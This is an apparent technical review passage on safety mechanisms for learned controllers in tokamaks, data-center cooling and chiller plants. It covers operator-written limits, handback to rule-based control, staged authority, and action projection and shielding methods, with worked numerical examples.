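The reward covers current, density, shape and coil limits, but not plasma pressure or fusion output. Adishchev and colleagues suggest that an optimizer could run on top of the policy to search for scenarios with better performance, eventually including energy gain. They consider the policy accurate enough for design but not for real-time control, where they say a conventional controller can do better.

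### Learned shutdown on TCV

Ending a discharge safely requires reducing both the plasma current and the stored energy, but reducing them can cause a disruption. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) cites a high-performance campaign at JET, a large tokamak in England, where most disruptions occurred during shutdown. In one scenario there, the disruption rate rose from about 20% to about 50% when operators raised the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes.

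One reason is the density limit. The Greenwald fraction measures how close a plasma is to this limit:

f = n·π·a²/I,

where n is the density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic meter, a the minor radius in meters and I the current in millions of amperes. The plasma tends to become unstable as f approaches 1. If the current halves while density and radius stay the same, f doubles. The current therefore can't fall much faster than particles leave the plasma, unless the plasma also shrinks.

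Wang and colleagues built a simulator that combines physics equations with neural networks. They trained it on 311 TCV shutdowns, of which only five came from high-performance plasmas, and those five were incomplete. The reward at each moment is

r = −c_t − c_W·W − c_I·I − penalties for broken limits,

where W is the stored energy and the c terms are weights. The first term is a constant charge for time. The limits apply to the Greenwald fraction, the edge safety factor, the growth rate of the vertical instability, and a measure of pressure relative to the plasma current. An episode ends successfully at 40 kA and 0.5 kJ.

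The team divides the limits into soft and hard, and the reward penalizes violations of both, with a small weight for soft limits and a large one for hard limits. A penalty applies only if more than 5% of the simulated conditions break the limit, so a plan that breaks the density limit in 4% of them isn't penalized for it. The team allows some violations because avoiding every possible one would make shutdown very slow, which is also risky. A reactor that just a few disruptions could damage might need a much lower threshold, though breaking one of these limits doesn't always cause a disruption.

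The policy's only input is time, so it produces a fixed plan for current, beam power and shape that engineers program before the discharge. It cannot respond to events during the shutdown.

| TCV discharges | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 | Original, 140 kA | Disrupted near 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 81635 | First learned plan | Reached the goal, then disrupted; poor shape control from a software fault |
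| 81741, 81745 | Debugging | Fault not fully fixed |
| 81751 | Learned plan with the fault fixed | Disrupted after losing vertical control |
| 81830, 82875, 82876 | Retrained with random shape errors | Ended at low current and energy |
| 82877, 82878 | Learned plan from 170 kA | Ended below 40 kA |

In discharge 81751, a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall increased the vertical growth rate about tenfold. The team then added random gap errors to the training simulations. Discharge 82875 had similar errors but almost no increase in the growth rate, although its plasma was more elongated. The new plan kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, which helps to stabilize it. The old plan was slightly more stable when the gap error was near zero, so a simulation without gap errors would have favored it.

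The team had no shutdown records for the 170 kA scenario, so these discharges tested the simulator beyond its data. The team published predictions made before the experiment. In discharge 82878, stored energy and density followed the predictions closely. Poor control of the plasma's shape caused larger errors in the edge safety factor and an earlier loss of high confinement than predicted. Discharge 82877 differed more from the predictions because a heating beam failed and a tearing instability was already present. The plan still ended the discharge safely, though the simulator had modeled neither.

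Compared with the five earlier high-performance shutdowns, the learned plans left significantly less stored energy when the plasma ended. The improvement in current was significant only when the two debugging discharges were excluded. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and conditions in a tokamak, such as the state of its walls, change between experiments. They also note that the learned plans were fairly simple, so a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones. In that case, the simulator would matter more than the learning algorithm.

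The simulator does not model impurity buildup or the growth of tearing instabilities, both of which contributed to disruptions at JET. Hardware failures also caused disruptions there, and the team considers robustness to such failures a priority for future work.

### Fusion power and wall heat on SPARC

SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, is meant to produce more fusion power than it takes to heat the plasma. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes a partnership to plan and control its discharges. The work uses TORAX, a plasma simulator that can run large numbers of virtual discharges before the machine starts.

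The planning work aims to maximize fusion power under different constraints, or to make a discharge robust to uncertainty about the machine. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* describes a similar goal for real-time control, to maximize fusion power within the machine's limits. Google has invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems and agreed to buy 200 megawatts from its first power plant.

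The second objective is to limit the heat load on the wall. At full power, SPARC's exhaust heat will land on a small area. One strategy is to move the plasma's magnetic field so that the heat sweeps along the wall, and Google DeepMind says the first phase of the collaboration is studying how learned controllers could do this.

Neither announcement gives a reward formula, weights or experimental results. Sweeping spreads the heat without reducing the total, so a reward would encourage sweeping only if it depended on the hottest part of the wall. An average would hide a hot spot, just as a building's average temperature can hide one cold zone.

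## Operator-written limits and handback in Google's and Trane's cooling plants

A cooling plant changes far more slowly than a plasma, so its operators have time to check a learned controller's commands before the equipment carries them out, and to take back control if they don't like the results. Google used both safeguards in 2018, when it let a learned system run data-center cooling directly. DeepMind, Google and Trane did the same in two commercial chiller plants, and their 2022 paper describes how they wrote the limits and what went wrong.

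### Google's eight mechanisms

Operators found that carrying out the 2016 system's recommendations by hand took too much effort and supervision, so the 2018 version acts by itself. Gasparik and colleagues describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. A program in Google's cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data center.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use.
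3. The program discards combinations whose predictions have low confidence, and any that break a limit on a list written by the operators.
4. It sends the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use to the data center.
5. The data center's own control system checks the command against a separate set of limits and then carries it out.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, DeepMind's version of the same announcement, list eight safety mechanisms:

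| Mechanism | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Only high-confidence actions reach the plant |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each command in the cloud and again on site |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program and the plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Detects broken limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state if the learned system breaks a limit |
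| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when learned control is off |
| Human override | Takes priority over any learned command |

The second check protects the plant from faults in the cloud software because the local system has its own limits, but it cannot catch a harmful command that neither list forbids. The monitoring does not detect unlisted harms either, so they continue until an operator notices and steps in. Gamble and Gao do not report how often failovers occurred or operators took over.

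Google also deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, and acknowledged that this gave up some energy savings. It did not estimate how much it gave up, but planned to widen the range later. The system still found savings inside the range. One operator said the system used winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

By the company's own figures, the improvement in kW/ton grew from 12% to about 30%. Gasparik and colleagues credit the growth in training data from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But their graph shows a trailing twelve-month average, and autonomous control had been running for less than a year. They do not explain what the earliest points average, so part of the rise could come from pre-launch months dropping out of the average.

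### From ten million combinations to one command

The chiller controller that Luo and colleagues built with Trane had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. An action constraint limits a command, for example by capping a chiller's temperature setpoint at 42 °F (5.6 °C), so the program can check it before sending the command. An observation constraint limits a future sensor reading, for example by requiring the supply water to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), so the program can only predict whether a command will meet it.

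Every five minutes the controller goes through these steps, and it has about a minute to finish:

1. **Generate candidates.** Trying just four values for each continuous setting would give about 10 million combinations. The program builds the combinations one setting at a time and drops those that break an action constraint, which leaves about 100,000. Most are close to the current settings, and a few are further away.
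2. **Predict.** Ten neural networks estimate the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes for each candidate. They also estimate the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 limited readings will reach. All ten learn from the same data, but each starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order.
3. **Filter.** The program takes the average of the ten predictions for each limited reading and adds one standard deviation, a measure of how much the networks disagree. If the result is over the limit, it removes the candidate.
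4. **Choose.** In 95% of cases the program picks the lowest predicted power, again after adding one standard deviation. In the other 5%, about 14 times a day, it picks at random from the remaining candidates. These random choices favor candidates that look efficient but that the networks disagree about, so that the controller learns what they do.
5. **Send.** The building management system runs its own safety checks and can change the command before it reaches the equipment.

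Suppose the limit on supply temperature is 45 °F and the networks predict an average of 44.6 °F for each of two candidates, with standard deviations of 0.3 °F and 0.6 °F. Adding the standard deviation to the average gives a cautious estimate of 44.9 °F for the first candidate, which the program keeps, and 45.2 °F for the second, which it removes.

One standard deviation is a modest margin. If prediction errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, a candidate right at the edge of the margin would break the limit about one time in six. The networks can also make the same error because they share training data. They predict only 15 minutes ahead, so the team handled the two-hour rule on chiller switching separately.

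Luo and colleagues chose filtering because they found it very hard to get penalty values for the observation constraints and impossible to guarantee a hard limit on future readings. The managers accepted some small violations, but nobody could say how heavily to penalize them. The filter doesn't need penalty values, but it treats a predicted excess of 0.1 °F the same as one of 5 °F. The team still had to choose the number of standard deviations, which acts partly like a weight because a larger number gives up energy savings for safety.

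### What managers could and could not write down

Trane and the facility managers wrote the list of limits specifically for this controller, because the managers had never needed one before. The managers could recognize a problem when they saw one, but they could not list every possible violation in advance. An experienced operator can handle exceptions as they come up. The learned controller searches 100,000 combinations and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use that the written limits allow, so a missing limit matters more.

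Some limits were also hard to express. One of them was

t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (o − l₂)·(h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂)))),

where t is a measured temperature and the other symbols are a mixture of live readings and values that the manager could change. If h₁ is lower than l₁, the permitted temperature falls steadily from l₁ + 3 to h₁ + 3 as the reading o rises from l₂ to h₂, and it never exceeds h₃. An operator might express a rule of this shape as "send colder water on hot days."

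Sometimes the controller produced no command. The team traced these cases to limits that contradicted each other and left no permitted command, and worked with Trane to fix the limits. In an invented example, one limit requires two water pumps whenever two chillers run, and another allows only one pump when demand is low. If two chillers are running when demand drops, every command breaks one of these limits.

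Luo and colleagues found other errors by regularly comparing the learned controller's decisions with those of the old rule-based controller. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed the limits. Other limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

Some sensors also used different units from the limits. A cap of 45 written in Fahrenheit would never restrict a chilled-water reading in Celsius.

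An overly tight limit can be noticed because it blocks useful commands or produces an empty list of allowed commands, whereas a missing limit does neither. Luo and colleagues describe limits that were too tight or that conflicted, but none that were missing. Looking for commands that the old rules never gave would not show whether a limit was missing, because the learned controller needed new commands to save energy.

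Managers may find it easier to rank limits than to assign each one a numerical penalty. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) ranks the hard limits by seriousness in its reward for a simulated campus plant. When the agent breaks several limits, only the most serious one counts, and energy use affects the reward only when the agent breaks none. The ranking still needs expert judgment, and it doesn't help with limits that nobody thought to include.

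### Returning control to the rules

In the plants that Luo and colleagues studied, the old rules had control by default. The learned controller sent recommendations, but the plant ignored them until an operator switched on AI control. Control went back to the rules in three situations:

- the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount;
- it produced no command, because of a software fault or conflicting limits;
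- the research team or Trane became uncomfortable with its recommendations and switched it off.

After a manual shutoff, Trane had to turn the switch on again by hand. Manual shutoff covers harms that nobody wrote down, but only when a person recognizes them.

Handback makes a plant safer only to the extent that rule-based control can recover from the plant's state at that point. When a broken limit triggers handback, the plant is already out of bounds. If a chiller has just stopped, the two-hour rule may also delay restarting it. Rule-based control sometimes broke the limits too, so handback doesn't guarantee compliance.

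Luo and colleagues do not report how many times control went back to the rules, or why. Those counts would help show how much the plants depended on the safeguards, and whether the main problem was the written list of limits (if most handbacks came from conflicting limits) or the predictions (if most came from broken limits).

### Two three-month trials

The first site was a university plant that cools several campus buildings. The second was a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the 9% saving was at the campus and the 13% saving was at the complex.

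Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and the rules ran on alternate days, so both worked in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The team left out the first two hours after each changeover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, and compared the controllers only within each group. This design is much stronger than comparing a plant with its own past performance. But a heavy building can store heat for longer than two hours, so one controller could still leave stored heat for the other to remove the next day.

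Other plants could save more or less than the trials showed. Trane had tuned the rules before the trials, so the learned controller would probably save more when compared with an average plant's rules. But it saved most in cool weather at low demand. It saved less in hot weather at high demand, when the equipment was close to its maximum capacity and the controller had few options. The trials ran in the season between hot and cool weather, and one stopped for part of August, so the percentage saving over a whole year in a hot climate could be smaller.

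In one trial the savings grew over time. Luo and colleagues suggest three possible causes: more data, software fixes and autumn weather, but they could not separate their effects.

The researchers' evidence on broken limits is a chart from one trial. They state that the learned controller satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, at a "comparable rate" to the rule-based controller, but they give no percentages in the text and don't say how large the violations were or how long they lasted.

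The paper also claims that occupants' comfort stayed the same, based on the limits the managers set rather than a survey of occupants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

### A limit on a sensor reading

When the learned controller set a chiller to 47 °F, the plant still met its 45 °F limit, because the limit applied to the shared sensor, which read 2 °F lower than the chiller's own sensor.

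Luo and colleagues treat the shared sensor as correct and say the controller was compensating for a miscalibrated chiller sensor. The two readings alone cannot prove that, because three different explanations would produce them. The next table gives the true water temperature under each.

| Explanation | Water temperature, chiller set to 45 °F | Water temperature, chiller set to 47 °F |
|---|---|---|
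| Shared sensor is accurate | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| Each sensor is wrong by 1 °F, in opposite directions | 44 °F | 46 °F |
| Chiller sensor is accurate | 45 °F | 47 °F |

The controller's behavior and the log are the same in all three rows, but at 47 °F the water is within the limit only in the first. Luo and colleagues also note that the two sensors may disagree even when both are perfectly calibrated, because they are in slightly different places. Someone would have to measure the water with a third, trusted thermometer to find out which row applies.

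Recalibration could cause the opposite problem. Suppose a technician corrects the chiller's sensor, so that a setting of 47 °F now gives 47 °F at the shared sensor. The controller might still allow that setting because its networks, trained on the old data, predict 45 °F. The shared reading would exceed the limit until new data corrected the networks or the violation triggered a handback. Luo and colleagues list such shifts among their main difficulties but do not describe how the controller responded.

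An action constraint of 45 °F on the chiller's setpoint would prevent water that is too warm in the last row of the table, but would force 2 °F of unnecessary cooling in the first. A limit on the gap between the two sensors' readings would be more useful, since it could alert staff before the controller learned to work around the difference.

### Costs outside the plant's meter

The learned controller sometimes pushed the chilled-water temperature toward its upper limit, because a chiller uses less energy to make warmer water. Warmer water may have two drawbacks that the plant's energy meter does not record.

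The reward leaves out some energy use, including the electricity for the fans that blow air through the building. When the water is warmer, the valve on a cooling coil can open wider, and the extra flow keeps the air at the same temperature. The plant's pumps use more energy to supply that flow, and the reward includes that energy. If the valve is already fully open, the air leaving the coil gets warmer, and many systems then move more air to deliver the same cooling.

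As an invented example, if the plant draws 200 kW and the fans draw 100 kW, a 9% saving at the plant is 18 kW. Fan power rises with the cube of airflow, so 6% more air would add 19 kW and cancel the saving. The extra fan power in the trials was probably smaller, because the learned controller saved most at low demand, when most valves have room to open. On hot days at high demand, the extra fan power would be larger and the plant's saving smaller.

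Warmer supply water also removes less moisture from the air. Air at 24 °C and 50% relative humidity loses moisture only on surfaces colder than about 13 °C. The controller could choose chiller temperatures from 40 to 52 °F (4.4 to 11.1 °C). Water warms as it crosses the coil, so water that enters at 11 °C leaves much of the coil too warm to dry the air. The room could then hold its target temperature but feel clammy. Water at 45 °F (7.2 °C) still dries the air, so the limit on supply temperature may have protected occupants from this, whether or not the managers intended it to.

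Luo and colleagues say the purpose of a cooling system is to keep temperature and humidity in a comfortable range, but they do not report indoor humidity or the buildings' fan electricity under either controller. The savings of 9% and 13% are therefore for the cooling plant alone, and the difference from whole-building savings could be negligible or substantial.

Musgrave and colleagues use a reward with an even narrower boundary. Their agent sets the flow of water through each chiller, but the reward counts only the chillers' electricity, not the pumps'. They fixed the water at 6 °C, which removes the humidity problem. Over two months, their model gave 66.5 MWh under the agent and 92.4 MWh under the existing rules, a saving of 28%.

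The agent raised the chillers' average efficiency from 8.03 to 8.81 units of cooling per unit of electricity, which explains a saving of only about 9%. The rest would have to come mainly from producing roughly a fifth less cooling. Musgrave and colleagues describe this as a better match between supply and demand. If their estimate of demand is too low, part of the saving would come from not supplying cooling that the buildings needed. The agent also ran chillers below their minimum load more often than the rules did, for short periods when demand was very low.

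### Staged authority in newer deployments

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China during 2024. It set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit. The data center's operator let it control four of a room's 11 units at first, then six, and finally all of them, which limited the harm an early mistake could do.

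The team trained the controller only on records of past operation and penalized it for moving far from the recorded commands. Its reward also included soft penalties for high temperatures in the cold aisles and, on the advice of the site's engineers, in the air leaving the units. Over 2,000 hours the team observed no violations, and the cold aisles stayed below their 25 °C limit in a two-week test. The conventional controller ran in the following two weeks, so the comparison is weaker than if the two controllers had alternated daily.

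Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21% in the cooling system, but they measured only the electricity of the air-cooling units relative to that of the servers. The controller slowed the fans and opened the cold-water valves slightly more, which moved some work to the water side, which they did not measure. The plant-only reward had the opposite gap, since it left out the fans. Leaving out the water side probably matters less, because the chillers have to remove almost the same heat either way and the extra energy goes mostly to pumping. In one room the units drew about 25 kW while the servers drew 555 kW, so even a 21% saving is about 1% of the servers' consumption.

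Other companies restrict what the controller may change. At Meta, separate control loops handle temperature and humidity, which the airflow policy cannot change. When Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) appeared, the company was extending the method from its pilot region to its other existing data centers. In *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, Benitez (2026) describes a similar approach at the data-center company Equinix, which makes small airflow adjustments and uses guardrails to keep recommendations within safe ranges. Both accounts come from the companies. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms.

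*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a longer handover, which nobody has yet carried out with a controller trained on the benchmark. After training and hardware tests, the controller would run in "shadow mode," where operators log the commands it computes from live data and compare them with the existing system's. It would then control a less critical part of the plant under supervision.

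Shadow mode carries no risk to the servers and would expose conflicting limits and commands outside the permitted range. It is a poor test of limits on future readings because the plant never carries out the logged commands, so nobody sees their effects. Luo and colleagues had the same difficulty with the old rules' records, which were too repetitive to show the effects of many other commands.

The fallback rules also need maintenance. In *The intelligent loop*, written for the Uptime Institute, Talib (2025) warns that learned control can introduce new problems, such as oscillations from poor tuning, instability from faulty sensors, and staff no longer understanding what the plant is doing. She asks whether a plant should depend on the learned controller or be able to run safely, though less efficiently, without it. In the Trane trials, the rules ran on alternate days, so staff would have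 noticed if they stopped working well. Once a learned controller is in permanent use, the rules might go unused for months while the chillers age and the load changes. An operator could check them by running them one day a month, which would reduce a 9% saving to about 8.7%.

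## Correcting unsafe actions by projection and shielding

Luo and colleagues' chiller controller compared about 100,000 candidate commands and discarded those it predicted would break a limit. Most learned policies output a single command, so they provide no alternative if it is unsafe. Engineers can add a shield, a component outside the policy that checks each command and adjusts or replaces it before the equipment carries it out.

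### Five ways to correct a command

Suppose a room is at 25.8 °C and must stay at or below 26 °C. In the next step it warms by 0.5 − u degrees, where the cooling command u is between 0 and 1. The policy proposes u = 0.1, which would take the room to 26.2 °C.

Clipping limits the command u to a fixed range. A range of 0.2 to 1 raises u to 0.2, and the room still reaches 26.1 °C because the range does not depend on the temperature. A minimum of 0.5 would stop the room from ever warming, but it would also cool a room that is already at 20 °C.

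A shield can instead replace the command with a preset one, such as full cooling, whenever it predicts a violation. This keeps the room safe but uses far more cooling than necessary.

Projection picks the allowed command closest to the proposed one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it as

minimize ½‖ũ − u‖² subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0,

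where u is the proposed command, ũ the corrected one, x the state of the plant, and s a function that is zero or negative when the command is safe. In the room, s = 25.8 + 0.5 − ũ − 26 = 0.3 − ũ. Any command of at least 0.3 is safe, so projection raises u from 0.1 to 0.3 and the room reaches exactly 26.0 °C.

A control barrier function h measures how far the plant is from its limit, here h = 26 − T. The shield allows a command only if

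h(next) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(now),

where κ is a fraction that the designer chooses. With κ = 0.5, the room may use up half of its remaining 0.2 degrees in one step, so u has to be at least 0.4. With κ = 1, the condition is the same as the plain limit. A smaller κ makes the room approach the limit more slowly.

A check that looks only one step ahead can still let the plant reach a state from which no command can keep it within its limits. Suppose a room must stay at or below 26 °C, and after the next step the sun will warm it by 1.2 degrees per step for three steps, while cooling removes at most 1.0. Even at full cooling the room will gain 0.6 degrees, so it must be at 25.4 °C or below when the sunny steps begin. A shield that checks reachable states finds this by working backward from the limit, which gives maximum temperatures of 25.8 °C before the last sunny step, 25.6 °C before the middle one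 and 25.4 °C before the first.

| Correction | Command carried out | Temperature after the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 26.2 °C |
| Clipping to 0.2–1 | 0.2 | 26.1 °C |
| Replacement by full cooling | 1.0 | 25.3 °C |
| Projection | 0.3 | 26.0 °C |
| Barrier function, κ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 25.9 °C |
| Reachability shield, sunny spell ahead | 0.9 | 25.4 °C |

A set of states is controlled invariant if some command can always keep the plant inside it. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes such sets from data by backward recursion, with a probabilistic guarantee. Its shield only filters commands, so it works with any learning algorithm.

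### What each guarantee assumes

Projection keeps the room at 26.0 °C only if the model of the room is right. If real cooling is 20% weaker than modeled, the command of 0.3 removes only 0.24 degrees, and the room reaches 26.06 °C. The designer can plan for weak cooling by requiring u = 0.375. If the cooling then works as modeled, the room ends at 25.93 °C and uses a quarter more cooling than it needed.

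A wrong reading can also hide a violation, as with the chiller sensors in the Trane trials. If the thermometer reads 0.2 °C too low, the room ends at 26.2 °C while the log shows 26.0 °C.

Projection also needs a safe command to exist. If the cooling unit can supply only 0.2, the room reaches at least 26.1 °C and the projection problem has no solution. The designer then needs a second rule, such as choosing the command with the smallest violation. Returning to rule-based control, as in the Trane trials, would not help in this room because it would rely on the same cooling unit.

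| Correction | Model | Sensors | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | None needed, but it protects only the command range | None needed | Always possible |
| Replacement by a rule | Must predict when to step in | Must show the true state | The rule must be strong enough when it takes over |
| Projection | Must predict the next step | Must show the true state | A safe command must exist now |
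| Barrier function | Must predict the next step | Must show the true state | A safe command must exist at every step |
| Reachability shield | Must cover all later steps and disturbances | Must show the true state | Built in, if the plant starts inside the set |

If the limit is linear in the command, so that b·u ≤ c, projection needs no optimizer. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses the formula

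ũ = u − b·max(0, b·u − c)/‖b‖².

In the room b = −1 and c = −0.3, which again gives 0.3. The paper calls this projection always feasible, but the formula puts no upper limit on the command, and real fans and chillers have one. The correction also becomes very large when b is close to zero, that is, when the command barely affects the plant.

Other designs learn the safety check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a network to predict whether the plant will stay safe over a fixed number of future steps, then makes the smallest change to the command that leads the network to predict safety. Engineers don't have to define the safe set by hand, but the shield is only as accurate as the network, and a safety margin covers only errors smaller than the margin.

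Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list barrier functions, Lagrangian learning and projection together as formal ways to enforce hard constraints. Lagrangian learning doesn't really belong on that list, because it adjusts a penalty during training and does not check individual commands.

### Which action the agent learns from

A learning algorithm stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In the room example, the stored action could be either the 0.1 that the policy proposed or the 0.3 that the equipment carried out.

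If the algorithm stores the proposed action, it learns as if the shield were part of the plant. Every proposal from 0 to 0.3 leads to the same temperature and the same energy use, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. A perfectly trained critic would rate all these proposals equally, so nothing would push the policy toward 0.3. The policy can end up proposing no cooling at all and leaving the shield to control the room near its limit. The room then overheats if engineers remove the shield, and as long as the shield stays in place, every error in its model affects the room directly.

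If the algorithm stores the executed action, its records describe the plant correctly. But the critic never sees an unsafe action, so its ratings of unsafe actions are guesses. To improve the policy, the algorithm also has to calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the corrected command. For proposals below 0.3, the corrected command doesn't change, because 0.1 and 0.15 both become 0.3, so the policy again gets no signal to improve.

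For algorithms that learn from the probability of each action, Markgraf and colleagues use an unbiased formula that combines the reward from the corrected action with the probability of the proposed one. Treating the corrected action, 0.3, as the policy's own choice would use the wrong probability.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that both approaches have the same optimal value, so they differ in how well training reaches it. The two were compared on four simulated tasks, one of which was to keep a building near its setpoint at low electricity cost. With TD3, the algorithm used in the Tokyo ventilation study, treating the shield as part of the plant worked clearly better on three tasks, including the building. Some runs that learned through the correction never converged. With another algorithm, A2C, the two approaches produced identical policies, as the theory predicted. Errors in the critic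 may explain why treating the shield as part of the plant did well with TD3, since an imperfect critic doesn't give all unsafe proposals exactly the same value.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for each correction from the reward:

penalty = w·‖u − ũ‖².

At w = 1, the penalty is 0.04 for proposing 0.1 and zero for proposing 0.3, which encourages the policy to propose safe commands itself. However, someone again has to choose a weight, and on one task large weights made performance much worse.

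Markgraf and colleagues also trained a second critic to predict future corrections. With this critic or a simpler penalty, learning through the correction matched or beat the usual remedy under TD3, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Their main comparison uses the best of four weights for each method, which leaves out some of the tuning effort.

### Projection with a physical model of the data hall

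A data hall is harder to model than the room because its temperature does not respond linearly to airflow. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) introduced Safari, a method designed for this problem in a single hall. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extended it to two halls and to halls with uneven temperatures. All the tests ran in simulation.

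A DDPG policy sets the temperature and flow of the supply air every 15 minutes. Its reward favors a hall temperature near a target, usually 21 °C, and penalizes the site's total power use, including the servers. When only a reward penalty discouraged high temperatures, some policies exceeded the 32 °C safety limit more than 1,000 times in 50 days of training, sometimes by 15 °C or more.

Safari adds two stages:

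1. Before the policy controls anything, it learns to imitate the conventional controller from past records. The same records fit a heat-balance equation that predicts the hall's temperature from the supply air and the heat of the servers.
2. During training on the plant, the equation predicts the result of each command. If the predicted temperature is over the limit, the program finds the smallest change to the command that brings it back.

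Imitation shortened later training from about 400 days to 50. The physical equation is useful because the conventional controller's records contain no unsafe states. A neural network trained on those records predicted unsafe temperatures badly, and it needed data from random, sometimes unsafe commands to bring its average error below 0.5 °C. The physical equation's predictions stayed within 0.9 °C using only the ordinary records.

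Wang and colleagues tried several versions, including Safari-1, which assumes that the hall settles fully within each 15-minute step, and Safari-2, which models how the temperature changes during the step. The next table compares them with other methods over 50 days of training. The larger counts are approximate, calculated from the team's reported ratios.

| Method | Violations | Size exceeded by a quarter of violations |
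|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | about 500 | 14.5 °C |
| Full cooling after an unsafe reading | about 360 | 7.6 °C |
| Projection with a linear model | about 500 | 2.3 °C |
| Safari-1 | about 450 | 1.5 °C |
| Safari-2 | 5 | 0.8 °C |

Projection with the linear model broke the limit about as often as the penalty did, although by much less. As in the room with weak cooling, the optimizer finds a command that just meets the limit according to the model, so even a small prediction error can cause a violation. The rule that switches to full cooling after an unsafe reading acts only once the hall has overheated.

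Safari-2 applies the limit to the average predicted temperature over the step, so a hall that warms steadily from 30 to 33.5 °C would pass with an average of 31.75 °C. It also assumes that server power stays constant during the step. Safari-3 instead assumes the fastest rise in server power found in past records, which adds a safety margin.

The team tested these two versions on a usage record from a real data center with 4,000 servers:

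| Controller | Average total power | Violations | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.7 kW | Not reported | Not reported |
| Penalty in the reward | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 4.5 °C |
| Safari-2 | 81.3 kW | 42 | 0.7 °C |
| Safari-3 | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.3 °C |

Safari-3 used 2.7 kW more than the controller with only a penalty, so correction reduced the saving from 28.2% to 25.7%. In the hall with uneven temperatures, a policy trained with no safety term saved 15.2% compared with a PID controller, and Safari saved about 14%. Correction therefore reduced the saving by between one and three percentage points in these simulations.

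The shield probably reduced performance only slightly because the 32 °C limit was 11 °C above the usual target temperature. A trained policy rarely needs to approach such a limit, so the shield mostly blocks exploratory commands. In a heated house, where the policy that uses the least energy keeps the temperature at the edge of the comfort band, a shield would intervene far more often, and any safety margin would use extra energy at almost every step.

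The savings are also hard to transfer to a real site. The conventional controller only adjusted the supply temperature to hold the hall at its setpoint, while the learned one also chose the airflow. The simulator uses the same kind of heat-balance equation as Safari, so the shield's model had an advantage it would not have in a real hall.

The safe command nearest to the policy's proposal does not necessarily use the least energy. Safari's published formula treats a 1 °C change in supply temperature and a 1 kg/s change in airflow as equally large, although the two can use very different amounts of energy. Measuring distance by energy use would fix this, but the corrected command would be further from the one the policy proposed.

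Wang and colleagues say that no shield of this kind can guarantee zero violations, because server load changes unpredictably. They suggest adding a backup outside the learned system, a standby cooling unit that blows cold air directly into the hot zone when sensors, read about every second, show that the limit is close. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a later method that uses a Lyapunov-based rule and judges safety for each rack instead of assuming one temperature for the whole hall.

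### Checking the policy instead of its commands

Another option is to prove before deployment that the policy never needs correcting. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (August 2026) attempts this for a comfort band of 20 to 26 °C in a simulated eight-zone home in Morocco, and does not change any commands while the policy runs.

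The proof depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output can change when an input changes. If every state the home could be in is close to a recorded state, the next temperature must be within a distance r of the recorded next temperature, where the constants determine r. If every recorded temperature is also at least r inside the comfort band, the home can never leave the band.

The study calculates r as 0.997 °C:

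r = 0.372 (zone temperatures) + 0.277 (weather and other readings) + 0.332 (the policy's response) + 0.016 (disturbances).

It reports a safety margin of 2.003 °C, which is 3 °C (half the width of the band) minus r. This does not mean that rooms stay two degrees away from the limits.

The proof requires all recorded temperatures to lie between about 21.0 and 25.0 °C. The study cites its annual temperature chart as confirmation, but describes the temperatures only as staying between 20 and 26 °C. If any fall outside the narrower range, the theorem does not apply, even if the simulated home never left its comfort band.

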